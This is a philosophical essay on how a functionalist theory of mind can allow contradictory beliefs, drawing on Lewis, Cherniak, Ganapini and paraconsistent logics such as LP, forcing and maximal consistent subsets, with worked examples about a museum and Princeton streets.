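On the undivided view, one system can hold contradictory beliefs without being divided into fragments. This view fits cases like Johnston's smoker, who brings both of his beliefs to the same decision. It is also what one would expect if the mind stores beliefs as a notebook stores sentences. A notebook can contain a sentence on one page and its denial on another, and the contradiction has no effect until someone reads both.

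### Stored sentences and maps

The best-known version of this idea is the language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a person believes p if she has a mental sentence that means p and can use it in the ways characteristic of belief, such as drawing conclusions or working out how to get what she wants. The entry compares her to a robot that stores a sentence giving the chemical formula for water. When asked what water is made of, the robot finds the sentence and uses it to answer.

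Suppose Nora's sister once told her that the local museum is free on Sundays, and last month Nora read in a leaflet that it isn't. She stores both sentences. Last week a colleague asked where to take visitors on Sunday, and Nora suggested the museum, remembered the leaflet, and told him to bring money. This Sunday she wants a cheap outing with her nephews, remembers what her sister said, and sets off for the museum without her purse. She has learned nothing about prices since last week, so it would be odd to say she has changed her mind. To discover the contradiction, she would have to recall both sentences and compare them, and the hypothesis doesn't require her to do this whenever she stores a new one.

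Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that contradictory beliefs do not fit into a single web because both would have to guide a person at once. They ask how you would wash if you believed both that your bathtub was full of snakes and that it wasn't. But this problem comes from using all of one's beliefs at once, not from storing them in one place. The Web of Belief that they attack combines the two ideas, while a defender of the undivided view can accept a single store and deny that everything in it is active at once, as with Nora, who uses only a few sentences at a time.

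Storing beliefs as a map leaves less room for contradiction than storing them as sentences. Suppose a hiker learns that a mountain is 20 km north of a river, not 15 km as she had thought. If her beliefs form a map, moving the mountain also changes its distance from the north coast and the direction from the mountain to an oasis. If they are sentences, she can replace one and leave the rest alone, so she may still believe the old distance to the coast, which is inconsistent with the mountain's new position. The Stanford entry concludes that maps more easily explain how one correction can change many beliefs without effort, while sentences more easily explain why people sometimes fail to make those changes.

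For Nora to have contradictory beliefs on the map model, she would need two maps of the town, one with a free museum and one without. Most of the streets would appear on both, and something would have to select a map for each occasion. This would again partition her mind, so someone who thinks that all beliefs are map-like has little choice but to divide a contradictory believer into fragments. The division isn't needed if beliefs are sentence-like.

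Stored sentences also help with the problem about content. "The museum is free on Sundays" can get its content from its parts, and its denial can get its content from the same parts plus a symbol for "not". Both sentences can then have content even though no action could succeed if its success required both to be true. A functionalist must still explain what makes a mental symbol stand for museums, and the Stanford entry describes several options. Causal role might determine what the symbol represents, or it might determine only that the symbol represents something, not what it represents. The second option means giving up full-blown functionalism. A functionalist might also count causes from a creature's early life or evolutionary past among the symbol's "typical" causes.

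Even on the sentence model, there is a limit to how many contradictory beliefs a person can have. The symbol for "not" presumably has this meaning because of how people use it, and in particular because someone who accepts "not-p" typically rejects "p". Nora's muddle about the museum is a single exception, which hardly matters. But if she accepted both a sentence and its denial on most subjects, there would be no good reason to translate the symbol as "not".

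### How much rationality does belief require?

Lewis's theory also limits how irrational a believer can be. On his view, everyday psychology defines belief and describes believers as broadly sensible, so they are broadly sensible by definition. Lewis wrote that everyday psychology credits people with "a modicum of rationality", which Smithies and colleagues stress is less than perfect rationality. On their reading, a person is rational enough if others can reliably predict and explain her actions from her beliefs and desires.

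People may not meet even this standard. Nobody relying on everyday psychology would have predicted mistakes like the one Tversky and Kahneman found in people's forecasts about Björn Borg. If "belief" named only states that fitted everyday psychology exactly, such experiments might show that nobody has beliefs. Lewis answers that a state can count as a belief if it fits everyday psychology closely enough.

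The same answer helps with Nora. A relation that connects her to both propositions about the museum breaks the ban on contradictory beliefs once, but fits everyday psychology in thousands of other cases. Leaving out one of the two states would restore consistency, but that state does everything else one expects of a belief, and without it either her advice to her colleague or her trip without a purse would be hard to explain. The relation that includes both is the better candidate, so a functionalist can count her as a believer without dividing her beliefs.

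"Near enough" is not much of a standard, however. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, proposed something more definite, which comes to two requirements:

- A believer makes some, but not necessarily all, of the useful inferences from her beliefs.
- She removes some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arise among them.

The main reason for asking no more than this is that people have limited time and memory. Comparing every pair among 10,000 stored sentences would take about 50 million comparisons, and would still miss inconsistencies that involve three beliefs, like those about Ann, Bob and the key. One way to find every logical inconsistency is to draw up a truth table, which lists each combination of true and false. For 100 independent claims the number of rows is

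2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰

A machine that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish. Quicker methods exist for many sets of claims, but no known method is quick for all of them.

Nora's excuse is that she did not have both sentences in mind at once. Anyone who did would see the contradiction immediately, and a minimally rational person is supposed to avoid blatant contradictions. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argues that we cannot understand how rational a person's actions are without a theory of her memory. He replaces the highly idealized memory that philosophers had tacitly assumed with one that has at least two parts, active memory and storage. If only a little of what a person has stored can be active at a time, a contradiction that would be obvious in active memory may go unnoticed in storage for years. Cherniak also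 thinks that managing a memory involves dividing beliefs into compartments, so his standard of rationality does not by itself favour the undivided view over partition.

The word "some" is vague. Read literally, it would cover someone who drew one useful conclusion in her whole life. Smithies and colleagues raise this difficulty for every theory that requires minimal rationality. Unless defenders of such a theory say at least roughly how much rationality is enough, the requirement excludes nobody. Nora would meet any reasonable version of it, since she plans outings, gives advice and would correct herself if she noticed the conflict.

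### A community of madmen

Smithies and colleagues think that no amount of rationality is required. They concede that neither the experiments on reasoning nor the clinical evidence about delusions refutes Lewis, because the people in these studies are still rational in many ways. Their objection starts from real patients and moves by stages to imaginary ones:

1. Some patients with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, although they live contentedly with the "impostor" and show no concern for the missing spouse.
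2. They believe it because they are disposed to feel convinced of it, and this disposition is enough for belief.
3. We can conceive of a patient who is disposed to feel the same conviction, although it has no sensible connection with evidence, reasoning, action or speech.
4. So we can conceive of a belief that is not even minimally rational.
5. If one belief could be like this, so could every belief of every member of some species.
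6. So we can conceive of a whole community of believers who are not even minimally rational.
7. If the concept of belief required minimal rationality, even just as the normal case, we could not coherently conceive of such a community.
8. Therefore, the concept of belief does not require minimal rationality.

Lewis himself would stop at step 5. His theory allows a lone madman to have beliefs only because other members of his kind are normal. A species made up only of madmen has no normal members, so Lewis has to deny that they believe anything. As a result, two creatures could feel exactly the same conviction, but whether each had a belief would depend on the rest of its species. Lewis admitted that this was counterintuitive but saw no better option for a functionalist.

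A defender of Lewis would do better to reject step 2. Besides feeling convinced, real patients with Capgras delusion tell people about the impostor, and some defend the claim with evidence. Patients with other delusions even reason from them. A man with Cotard delusion concluded on a visit to South Africa that, since he was dead and it was hot, he must be in hell. The patient in step 3 does none of this, so he lacks much of what made it plausible to call the real patients believers.

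A feeling of conviction may not always come from a belief. The philosopher Richard Dub, cited in Bergamaschi Ganapini's *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, argues that a powerful feeling that something is true can lead a person to accept it without believing it. The philosopher Neil Levy suggests that people who sincerely assert something but do not act on it are often mistaken about what they believe.

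A conviction must also be a conviction *that* something is so. If the madman's feeling has no sensible connection with anything he sees, says or infers, it is hard to know what would make it about an impostor rather than the weather. Smithies and colleagues suggest that being convinced of different things feels different, and that these feelings, together with causal links to the outside world, may determine what the conviction is about. But step 3 depends on this theory, which they leave for later work.

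They are right, though, to ask Lewis's defenders why we should find mad pain conceivable but not mad belief. One answer is that people feel pain, while most beliefs go unfelt for years. They reply that an unfelt belief is a disposition to feel conviction when one considers the matter, which brings the argument back to step 2.

Their treatment of ordinary conflict is more useful to the undivided view. They disagree with Schwitzgebel about someone who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but often judges and acts otherwise. They think she believes what she affirms and also has other beliefs that conflict with it. A functionalist can agree, but for a different reason. Her sincere arguments and her judgements about particular people each need a belief to explain them.

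### Reacting to a contradiction

Bergamaschi Ganapini looks for a position between requiring beliefs to be mostly rational and requiring nothing of them. A strict requirement would leave people with too few beliefs, since many of the states we call beliefs resist evidence or have little effect on action. But if sincere assertion were enough, it would be hard to distinguish beliefs from imaginings and assumptions. She proposes that what marks a belief is how it reacts when the person detects that something is wrong. Applied to contradictory beliefs, her idea gives a principle like this:

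(a″) If someone believes p and believes not-p, and detects the conflict, this typically causes pressure to remove the conflict, and discomfort if she clearly fails to do so.

This principle describes causes and effects, unlike a ban on contradictory beliefs, so it fits a causal-functional theory. It allows Nora to hold both of her beliefs about the museum as long as she doesn't notice that they conflict. Once she notices, it predicts only a reaction, whereas Davidson thought that nobody could keep both beliefs while considering them together. The detection need not be conscious, and the reaction may be automatic.

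By contrast, a child can imagine being an elephant in one game and a pirate in the next without feeling any need to reconcile the two. A lawyer can accept at work that her client is innocent, whatever the evidence, without assuming it in her private life. Ganapini also applies her test to the superstition that people who clink glasses without making eye contact will have seven years of bad sex. The philosopher Andrew Huddleston says he holds this "naughty" belief while knowing it is false. Because the conflict doesn't bother him, Ganapini concludes that the superstition is not a belief.

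Ganapini draws on several explanations of why people should be bothered when they detect a conflict. One is the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger developed in the 1950s. On a recent version of the theory, conflicting attitudes are unpleasant because they push a person toward different actions and make it hard to decide. If this is right, the opposite effects that seemed to prevent contradictory beliefs from playing their causal roles cause the reaction that marks them as beliefs. Other explanations appeal to slow, careful reasoning, which can correct hasty judgements, or to the social disadvantage of defending a plainly incoherent view. Ganapini does not think her proposal requires any particular account of how the mind stores beliefs, so a defender of the undivided view can accept it.

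The reaction doesn't have to make people more reasonable. They may avoid the evidence that causes the conflict, dismiss it, or become more confident of what they already thought, and Ganapini counts all of these as ways of coping. But she goes too far when she writes that anyone who sees discomfort and attempts to avoid conflict is seeing a belief. Someone who wants both to move abroad and to stay near her parents may be just as uncomfortable and may talk herself out of one of the two, though both are desires. So the reaction can be at most one part of what makes a state a belief.

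### Keeping both beliefs

Suppose a friend points out to Johnston's smoker that he believes both that he will smoke again and that he won't. The smoker agrees but gives up neither thought. On Ganapini's account, this doesn't show whether both are really beliefs. If the conflict troubles him and he keeps trying to reconcile his record with his resolve, then the two thoughts have reacted as beliefs should, even though he has failed to restore coherence. If he shrugs and says that each thought is useful in its place, at least one of them looks more like the lawyer's assumption than a belief.

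On this account, the missing reaction cannot show whether the pessimistic thought or the hopeful one fails to be a belief, because a reaction to a contradiction belongs to the pair of states. Both thoughts might also pass every other test. Perhaps the smoker pays extra for a room where smoking is forbidden because he is sure he will not want a cigarette, and on the same day gives up a well-paid job in a bar because he is sure he would start again. These costly choices fit what he says he believes. It would be strange to deny that he has one of the beliefs merely because he is calm about the conflict. A functionalist can avoid this by emphasizing the word "typically" in (a″), so that one missing reaction does not outweigh the rest of the causal role.

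A few philosophers hold that "This sentence is false" is both true and false. They say so in print without any sign of distress, because they see nothing wrong with believing it. Ganapini could answer that beliefs react to detected *irrationality*, and that these philosophers detect a contradiction but do not think it irrational to believe it. This is a fair answer, but it makes her account harder to test. She makes a similar reply to Bortolotti, who had cited experiments in which people kept their answers after learning of a mistake. Ganapini says it is unclear whether these people accepted that they had made one.

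If we assume that every calm person has failed to detect any irrationality, nothing could count against the account. To test it, we need a separate sign of detection, such as whether the smoker can explain to someone else why his two beliefs cannot both be true and why this is a reason to give one up. If he could do this and still felt no pressure to change, while continuing to make sacrifices based on both beliefs, he would be a counterexample to the claim that beliefs *must* react, but not to the weaker claim that they typically do.

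### Two beliefs that never come to mind together

Partition and the undivided view both allow that Nora stores the two sentences about the museum and never recalls them together. The views need not differ about where she stores them, since for Bendaña and Mandelbaum a single database with limited access would work as well as two. Any remaining difference must concern how she recalls her beliefs, or what would happen if she recalled both together.

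On the undivided view in its simplest form, each sentence has its own cues. Suppose that Nora's sister also told her that the museum café had closed. Let p be the proposition that the museum is free on Sundays, q that the café has closed, and c Nora's situation, including everything around her that might jog her memory. If each sentence has its own cues, recalling one should make no difference to the other once the situation is fixed:

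Pr(she recalls p, given q and c) = Pr(she recalls p, given c)

If p and q belong to one fragment and the leaflet's claim, not-p, belongs to another, recalling q should make Nora more likely to recall p and less likely to recall not-p. One could test this by asking some people like Nora about the café before the price, and others about the price straight away.

The result might not be decisive, because sentences can be linked to one another as well as to their surroundings. The question about the café might remind Nora of her sister, and so of what she said about Sundays. A few such links would not amount to a fragment. But if the links formed dense clusters, with hardly any links between clusters, the undivided view would in effect be a partition view. To that extent, the two views differ in degree.

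The two views differ more clearly over what happens if Nora does remember both sentences. Partition explains how contradictory beliefs can coexist by keeping them apart, so it doesn't explain how both could survive together. Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect her mind to delete one or move it elsewhere. On the undivided view, both can stay where they are and even influence the same decision. Defenders of this view then have to explain how she avoids inferring everything from the contradiction, and how either belief can have its usual effects. She might promise her nephews a free afternoon and still go back for her purse. Going back for the purse would not be enough to show that she has both beliefs, since someone who was unsure about the price would also take some money. But an unsure person would say that she didn't know, and would not promise anything until she had checked.

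## How can a believer reason from contradictory beliefs without inferring everything?

Suppose Nora remembers both that the museum is free on Sundays (p) and that it is not (not-p). In classical logic, the kind that most textbooks teach, she can now prove anything at all, for example that the museum is on the moon (q):

1. p (she believes this)
2. not-p (she believes this too)
3. p or q (from 1, because "p or q" is true if p is)
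4. q (from 2 and 3, by ruling out p)

Logicians call this result explosion. The rule behind line 4 is disjunctive syllogism. People use it when, for example, they know that Ann or Bob has the key, learn that Ann doesn't, and go to Bob. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century, and nobody in antiquity seems to have accepted its conclusion. A logic in which contradictions do not entail everything is called paraconsistent. Someone can reason with such a logic without thinking any contradiction is true.

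Explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails everything, threatens any causal-functional theory on which beliefs typically cause the beliefs they entail. If this covers every entailment, Nora's contradictory beliefs about ticket prices should lead her to believe everything, including that the museum is on the moon. Nobody reacts to a contradiction this way. Her beliefs would also be harder to tell apart, because what makes a state the belief that p is partly which other beliefs it leads to, and with a contradiction among her premises, every belief would lead to all the others.

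People do sometimes infer line 3, so it is not enough to reply that minimal rationality requires only some useful inferences and that line 3 is useless. Suppose Lewis, when he was still muddled about Princeton, tells another passenger on the train, "Either this railway runs north-south or I'm a Dutchman." Later, on Nassau Street, he works out that the railway does not run north-south. If he remembers what he said, he needs only disjunctive syllogism to conclude that he is Dutch. Both steps are ordinary, so a theory has to explain why he would not put them together.

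Logicians have devised several ways to block the conclusion, and they disagree about what else Lewis may infer. Let N be the belief that Nassau Street runs roughly east-west, R that the railway runs roughly north-south, and P that the two are roughly parallel. (These capitals replace the earlier e, n and r.) Given ordinary geometry, any two are consistent and rule out the third:

N and P entail not-R
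R and P entail not-N
N and R entail not-P

### Reasoning within one fragment

The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski published one solution in 1948. He considered a discussion in which each participant is consistent but some disagree. A claim holds in the discussion if at least one participant asserts it. If Ann asserts p and Bob asserts not-p, then both claims hold, but "p and not-p" does not, because nobody asserts it. So adjunction, the rule that lets one conjoin any two claims, fails here. Adjunction is the logical counterpart of agglomeration, and a logic without it is called non-adjunctive.

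Lewis applies the same idea to one person, with fragments in place of participants. From his fragments, {N, P} and {R, P}, he could infer "N and P" and "R and P" but not "N and R", since no single fragment contained both N and R. The argument about the Dutchman fails for the same reason. "R or I'm a Dutchman" follows from the train fragment and not-R follows from the street fragment, but he does not combine premises from the two. Explosion from the single premise "R and not-R" remains valid but does no harm, because no consistent fragment contains that premise.

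The drawback is that any inference with two or more premises may now fail. Suppose Lewis believes in one fragment that a bookshop on Nassau Street closes at six, and in the other that the train arrives at half past six. He cannot conclude that he will find the shop shut, even though neither belief has anything to do with his contradictory ones. Even the step from p and "if p then q" to q can fail. Jaśkowski restored this step by reading the conditional as "if some participant asserts p, then q", but this changes what the conditional means.

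A later method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes under the name Chunk and Permeate, lets selected information pass between fragments. Its model is the early calculus, in which mathematicians treated an infinitely small quantity h as both zero and not zero. To find how fast x² changes, they first calculated

((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

To find the derivative of x², early users of the calculus divided by h, which requires that h not be zero. They then set h to zero and obtained the correct answer, 2x. This reasoning can be reconstructed by dividing the theory into chunks and letting only the equation pass from one chunk to the next, without the claim that h is not zero. Lewis could likewise use what he believed about a shop's closing time both when thinking about the street and when thinking about the train, but use his belief about the street's direction only in the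 first case. A theory of his mind would still have to explain what determines which beliefs pass.

### The logic of local reasoning

Computer scientists have their own formal version of fragments. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed several logics for people or machines with limited powers of reasoning. One of these, the logic of local reasoning, treats an agent as a society of minds, each with its own cluster of beliefs. In the full version, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), the clusters become "frames of mind". Each frame is a non-empty set of possible worlds, and there are two kinds of belief:

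- An agent believes p if p is true in every world in at least one frame.
- An agent *implicitly* believes p if p is true in every world that belongs to all the frames.

Lewis's frames are the sets f(street) and f(train) of the earlier model, so he again believes R and believes not-R but not their conjunction. This model adds implicit belief, which comes from pooling the frames. His two frames have no world in common, so he implicitly believes everything, and explosion returns. Implicit belief is a poor guide to what he would think if he put his beliefs together, because when he did so he gave up N and R.

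The logic determines what Lewis believes, but it does not include the contexts that select a frame, so it does not determine what he will do on the train. A causal-functional theory also has to explain what he does there.

A person's failure to combine her beliefs also does not show that her mind is divided. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) presents a logic that starts from a stored list of formulas instead of frames, and there too a person can believe p and believe q without believing "p and q". This fits the view that the mind is undivided. Wansing proves in *A General Possible Worlds Framework for Reasoning about Knowledge and Belief* that for each model of local reasoning there is another that makes exactly the same formulas valid but uses "non-normal" worlds, in which the usual laws of logic can fail. The laws governing a person's beliefs may thus be the same whether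 we describe her by frames or in some other way.

### Maximal consistent subsets

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor (1970) did not need to know how a believer's mind is divided. They started from the whole list of premises and looked for its maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent sets that would become inconsistent if one added anything else from the list. Lewis's three beliefs have three such subsets:

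{N, R}, {N, P}, {R, P}

In the version that the Stanford entry describes, a conclusion follows from the list if it follows from at least one maximal consistent subset. Each of the three beliefs then follows, and so do the denial of each and the conjunction of any two, but the conjunction of all three does not.

This method includes more than Lewis's account does. The pair {N, R} entails that the street and the railway are *not* parallel, so if Lewis had reasoned from it, he would have expected them to cross at a steep angle. But he recalls having N and R only in different fragments. The method depends only on which beliefs are consistent with each other, so it treats a pair he never used together like the pairs that guided him around town.

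On the other hand, it preserves beliefs unrelated to the conflict. S and T are consistent with everything else, so they belong to every maximal consistent subset, and Lewis can conclude that he will miss the shop.

A more cautious rule accepts only what follows from *all* the maximal consistent subsets, much as Lewis allowed a stricter notion on which a person believes only what is true in every fragment. None of N, R and P passes this test, because each is false according to the pair that leaves it out. What remains is that the actual world belongs to

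([N] ∩ [R]) ∪ ([N] ∩ [P]) ∪ ([R] ∩ [P])

In words, at least two of the three beliefs are true. This is wrong. Lewis later decided that the street and the railway both ran northeast-southwest, so only P was true. The rule allows only as many false beliefs as the inconsistency requires, which is one here, but Lewis had two.

When someone believes both p and not-p, the cautious rule lets them infer only logical truths, because nothing else follows from both subsets, {p} and {not-p}. This may be good advice for someone deciding what to conclude from two conflicting witnesses, but it describes Nora poorly, since she had made plans based on each belief.

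### The least number of cells

The Canadian logicians Peter Schotch and Ray Jennings measured how incoherent a set of beliefs is. Its level is the least number of consistent groups, or cells, that between them contain all of the beliefs. A consistent set has level 1. Lewis's beliefs cannot all go into one cell, but two are enough, so their level is 2. There are three ways to divide them:

- {N, R} and {P}
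- {N, P} and {R}
- {R, P} and {N}

Schotch and Jennings call their rule forcing. A conclusion follows if every division of the beliefs into the fewest possible cells has at least one cell that entails it. Cells may overlap, but this only adds beliefs to them, so it cannot remove any conclusion. Schotch and Jennings wanted to find inferences that do not make a set of beliefs more incoherent than it already is.

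N follows, because every division has a cell containing N, and R and P follow for the same reason. "N and R" does not follow. In the second division, N is in one cell and R in the other, and neither cell entails both. The other divisions similarly rule out "N and P" and "R and P". But however one puts three beliefs into two cells, two of them must share a cell, so this weaker conclusion follows:

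(N and R) or (N and P) or (R and P)

Forcing also yields the false claim that at least two of the beliefs are true, but unlike the cautious rule, it lets Lewis keep the three beliefs themselves. It does not let him infer not-R, since neither cell of the division {N, R} and {P} entails not-R. He would have contradictory beliefs only if he had drawn that conclusion and added it to the list.

The level depends on how the beliefs conflict, not on how many there are. Anna's 300 historical claims and her admission that one of them is false have level 2, because all the claims can go into one cell and the admission into another. The beliefs that a railway runs east-west, north-south and northeast-southwest would have level 3.

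Forcing blocks some harmless inferences. One can always put S and T in different cells, so "the shop closes at six and the train arrives at half past" does not follow, even though nothing conflicts with either belief. Lewis's muddle about directions therefore prevents him from combining any two independent facts about his evening. If he believed a single sentence of the form "p and not-p", no consistent cell could contain it. The level would then be infinite, and forcing would allow him to infer everything, as classical logic does.

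### Accepting the whole contradiction

The philosopher Graham Priest's logic LP (for "logic of paradox") lets someone combine all her beliefs and blocks explosion at the last step instead. A sentence in LP can be only true, only false, or both. Negation exchanges truth and falsity, so the negation of a sentence that is both is also both. A conjunction is true if both parts are true and false if either is false. A disjunction is true if either part is true and false if both are false. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are.

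Suppose R is both true and false, and "I'm a Dutchman" is false only:

| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| R or I'm a Dutchman | Both |
| Not-R | Both |
| I'm a Dutchman | False only |

The premises are at least true and the conclusion is not, so disjunctive syllogism is invalid.

Applying LP to all three beliefs requires adding the geometrical fact that connects them, G, which is "not (N and R and P)". In LP, N, R and P together entail "N and R and P", which contradicts G, and Lewis can believe both without inferring that he is Dutch. But he would then believe a conjunction of the form "p and not-p", which few people think anyone does. LP fits philosophers who accept that "This sentence is false" is both true and false, but not Lewis, who changed his mind as soon as he considered all three beliefs together.

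LP also rules out inferences that Lewis needs. If N is both true and false while R and P are true only, then G is also both true and false, and not-R is false only. So not-R does not follow from N, P and G, and Lewis could not use his beliefs about the street to work out anything about the railway. Even someone with consistent beliefs could not use LP to infer that Bob has the key. LP usually treats "if p then q" as "not-p or q", so even the step from p and "if p then q" to q is invalid.

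Adaptive logics, which the logician Diderik Batens pioneered, restore most of these inferences. They allow disjunctive syllogism on the assumption that the sentences involved are consistent, and withdraw the conclusion if a contradiction among them turns up. Someone who believes that Ann or Bob has the key, and that Ann doesn't have it, may infer that Bob does, then withdraw that conclusion on discovering that she also believes Ann has it.

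Lewis thinks that no sentence could be both true and false, though he admits that he cannot defend this to anyone who denies it. He instead uses LP to guard against ambiguity. Suppose Fred walked along the river bank and never went near the bank where he keeps his money. Someone might accept "Fred went to the bank or he is broke" with the river bank in mind, accept "Fred did not go to the bank" with the other bank in mind, and wrongly conclude that he is broke. If we can never remove all ambiguity from our language, reasoning in LP protects us from such mistakes. LP therefore suits people whose words only seem to contradict each other. The Stanford entry mentions another reading, in which the three values describe what someone is committed to, not what is true. Nora could then be committed to both claims about the museum although only one is true.

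### What each method allows

The methods give the following results for Lewis. The first four columns take geometry for granted, and the last includes G as a premise.

| Conclusion | Lewis's two fragments | Some maximal subset | All maximal subsets | Forcing | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, R and P, each alone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| N and P | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| N and R | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
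| N and R and P | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| At least two of N, R and P | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not-R | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| S and T | If in one fragment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anything whatever | No | No | No | No | No |

Only Lewis's fragments and Fagin and Halpern's frames are meant to represent divisions that exist in the believer. Rescher and Manor, and Schotch and Jennings, start with a single list of beliefs and divide it only to decide what follows, so their methods could apply to an undivided believer. LP requires no division.

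### Rules for reasoning and causes of belief

None of these logics is by itself a theory of how people think. In 2004 the philosopher John MacFarlane asked what the validity of arguments has to do with how people ought to reason. *John MacFarlane, on the Normativity of Logic for Thought* (2026) summarizes his answer, which considers several "bridge principles" connecting the two. One is that if A and B entail C, then anyone who believes A and B ought to believe C. Another is that she ought not to *disbelieve* C. In classical logic, Nora's contradictory beliefs entail that the museum is on the moon, so the first principle requires her to believe this and the second forbids her to disbelieve it. One can avoid both results by changing the logic, or by keeping it and rejecting the principles. Classical logic determines what follows from Nora's beliefs about the museum, but not whether she should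 accept what follows or drop one of those beliefs.

A functionalist needs a different link, between what a belief entails and what it typically causes. The psychologist Lance Rips treated the two as closely related when he argued that classical deductions are central to thinking. Johnston replies that such a view cannot accommodate rational inconsistency, and that classical logic does not apply to reasoning in any straightforward way. The functionalist can agree with her and still hold that people often make classically valid inferences, if something other than logic explains where they stop inferring.

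Looking for maximal consistent subsets is unlikely to be the explanation. Each additional contradictory pair, if it is independent of the others, doubles the number of subsets. Thirty such pairs would give

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

subsets, and the cautious rule requires a conclusion to follow from every one of them. Forcing raises a similar difficulty, because it concerns every way of dividing the beliefs into cells. These rules could be standards for judging which conclusions a set of beliefs supports, but a person could hardly follow them in her head.

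Reasoning within one fragment is easier to imagine as a psychological process, since it requires only that some beliefs do not come to mind. But the success of a non-adjunctive logic does not show that believers reason this way. In *Truth in Fiction*, Lewis applies the same method to inconsistent stories, extracting several consistent stories from each so that not everything comes out true in it. The method works there even though a novel has no memory or attention that could keep its parts separate. Support for the psychological claim has to come from evidence about recall and action.

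Logics that describe reasoning as it happens are more useful to a functionalist. *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-logics* treats inference as a series of steps in time, and the most advanced of its systems describe agents that can retract beliefs. At any moment such an agent has drawn only some conclusions, so when it reaches a contradiction, it can retract a belief before it infers anything absurd. Adaptive logics have a similar advantage because they let a reasoner draw an inference and later withdraw it.

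A model of this kind could explain why Lewis never concludes that he is Dutch, if it also kept track of his reasons. When he works out on Nassau Street that the railway does not run north-south, he may remember saying that either it did or he was a Dutchman. But his only reason for saying so was R, which he has just rejected, so the sensible thing is to withdraw the remark. By contrast, suppose a witness saw either Ann or Bob take the key but couldn't tell which. Learning that Ann doesn't have it gives the witness no reason to doubt what she saw, so she can ask Bob.

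## Is it enough that beliefs make their effects more likely?

A logic can stop someone from inferring everything from contradictory beliefs, but it does not determine what she will do. Call the walker who wants to go north Ruth. When she comes to the railway, she believes both that it runs north-south (p) and that it does not (not-p), and both beliefs are active at once. If each belief must produce its usual action, she cannot hold both beliefs.

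Functionalists can avoid this conclusion by giving beliefs a weaker, statistical causal role. Perhaps the belief that p only has to make Ruth *more likely* to follow the railway than she would be without that belief, and the belief that not-p only has to make her less likely to. Both can be true at once, just as a tailwind can speed a cyclist up while a heavy load slows her down.

Lewis had already loosened causal roles in two other ways. He let a state count as a belief if it fits most of everyday psychology, and later also if it plays the right role in most people. Both ideas help explain how Ruth can have contradictory beliefs, but neither predicts what she will do at the railway.

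### Fitting most of the theory

Lewis did not want a single false platitude to leave the mental terms without anything to name. His definition therefore uses a disjunction of all the conjunctions of *most* of the platitudes. If everyday psychology had only three platitudes, A, B and C, mental states would have to satisfy

(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

His detective story allows for mistakes in a similar way. Suppose the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17, but Y actually went at 11:37. Strictly speaking, the story is then true of nobody, but "Y" still names the person who fits the rest of it.

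Now suppose C is the platitude that nobody believes both p and not-p. Ruth is an exception to C, but her states can still be beliefs if A and B are true of them. However, her conflict may make other platitudes false too. If A is the platitude that people who believe p and want to go north will follow the railway, then A also fails whenever she leaves it. If the list of platitudes is long, enough others could still be true for her states to count as beliefs. But each platitude is either true or false, so this approach does not distinguish a belief that nearly kept Ruth on the railway from one that had no effect on her.

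### Playing the role in most people

In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis described a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. Lewis counted him as being in pain because the same state plays the usual role of pain in other people. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) extended the idea to beliefs. Lewis had once asked how to work out the beliefs of a man called Karl from the physical facts about Karl alone, and now thought this too individualistic. Karl might believe himself a fool even if the best interpretation of him in isolation would not include that belief.

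Elliott clarifies the idea in *Of Mice and Madmen* by distinguishing between verifying a role and occupying it. A state *verifies* a role for one person to the extent that it has the right causes and effects in him. Whether it *occupies* the role for a population depends on how well it verifies the role for its members. A totally paralysed man's pain does not fully verify the role of pain, because he cannot flinch. It can still occupy that role perfectly, since everyday psychology describes what is normal in a population and allows for exceptions.

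Ruth's belief that p likewise does not behave as its role specifies whenever she leaves the railway, but the same kind of state occupies that role for people in general. This could be true even if everyone had a few contradictory beliefs. Suppose each person has 10,000 beliefs, including ten contradictory pairs. Nobody is then fully consistent, but 9,980 of each person's beliefs, or 99.8 per cent, contradict none of the others, so what beliefs typically do would hardly change.

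Elliott finds a different problem with defining mental states by what is typical. In a large population, one person makes little difference to what is typical. If one resident of Los Angeles swapped places with a New Yorker two feet taller, the average height in Los Angeles, a city of about 4 million people, would rise by only about 150 nanometres.

An example shows why this matters for contradictory beliefs. Let N be the state that occupies the role of the belief that not-p for people in general. Suppose that Lennie is in N and also in the state that occupies the role of the belief that p. Define a contrived state, N*, that is the same as N for everyone except Lennie, for whom it is some state he is never in. N* occupies the role almost exactly as well as N, because the two differ for only one person among millions. If N* is the belief that not-p, Lennie does not have contradictory beliefs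 after all.

Elliott concludes that, on Lewis's theory, for any person and any consistent set of beliefs, some best-fitting interpretation will probably give that person those beliefs. He offers this as a reason to repair the theory rather than reject it, and one repair he discusses gives naturalness a new role. Here, that might mean preferring N to a state that makes an exception for one man. Without a repair like this, a functionalist who relies on what is typical cannot say definitely that Lennie, or anyone else, has contradictory beliefs.

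### Changing the odds

A statistical role depends on the difference that a state makes in Ruth herself. The belief that p plays its part at the railway if

Pr(she follows the railway, given the belief) > Pr(she follows the railway, without the belief)

where everything else about her stays the same.

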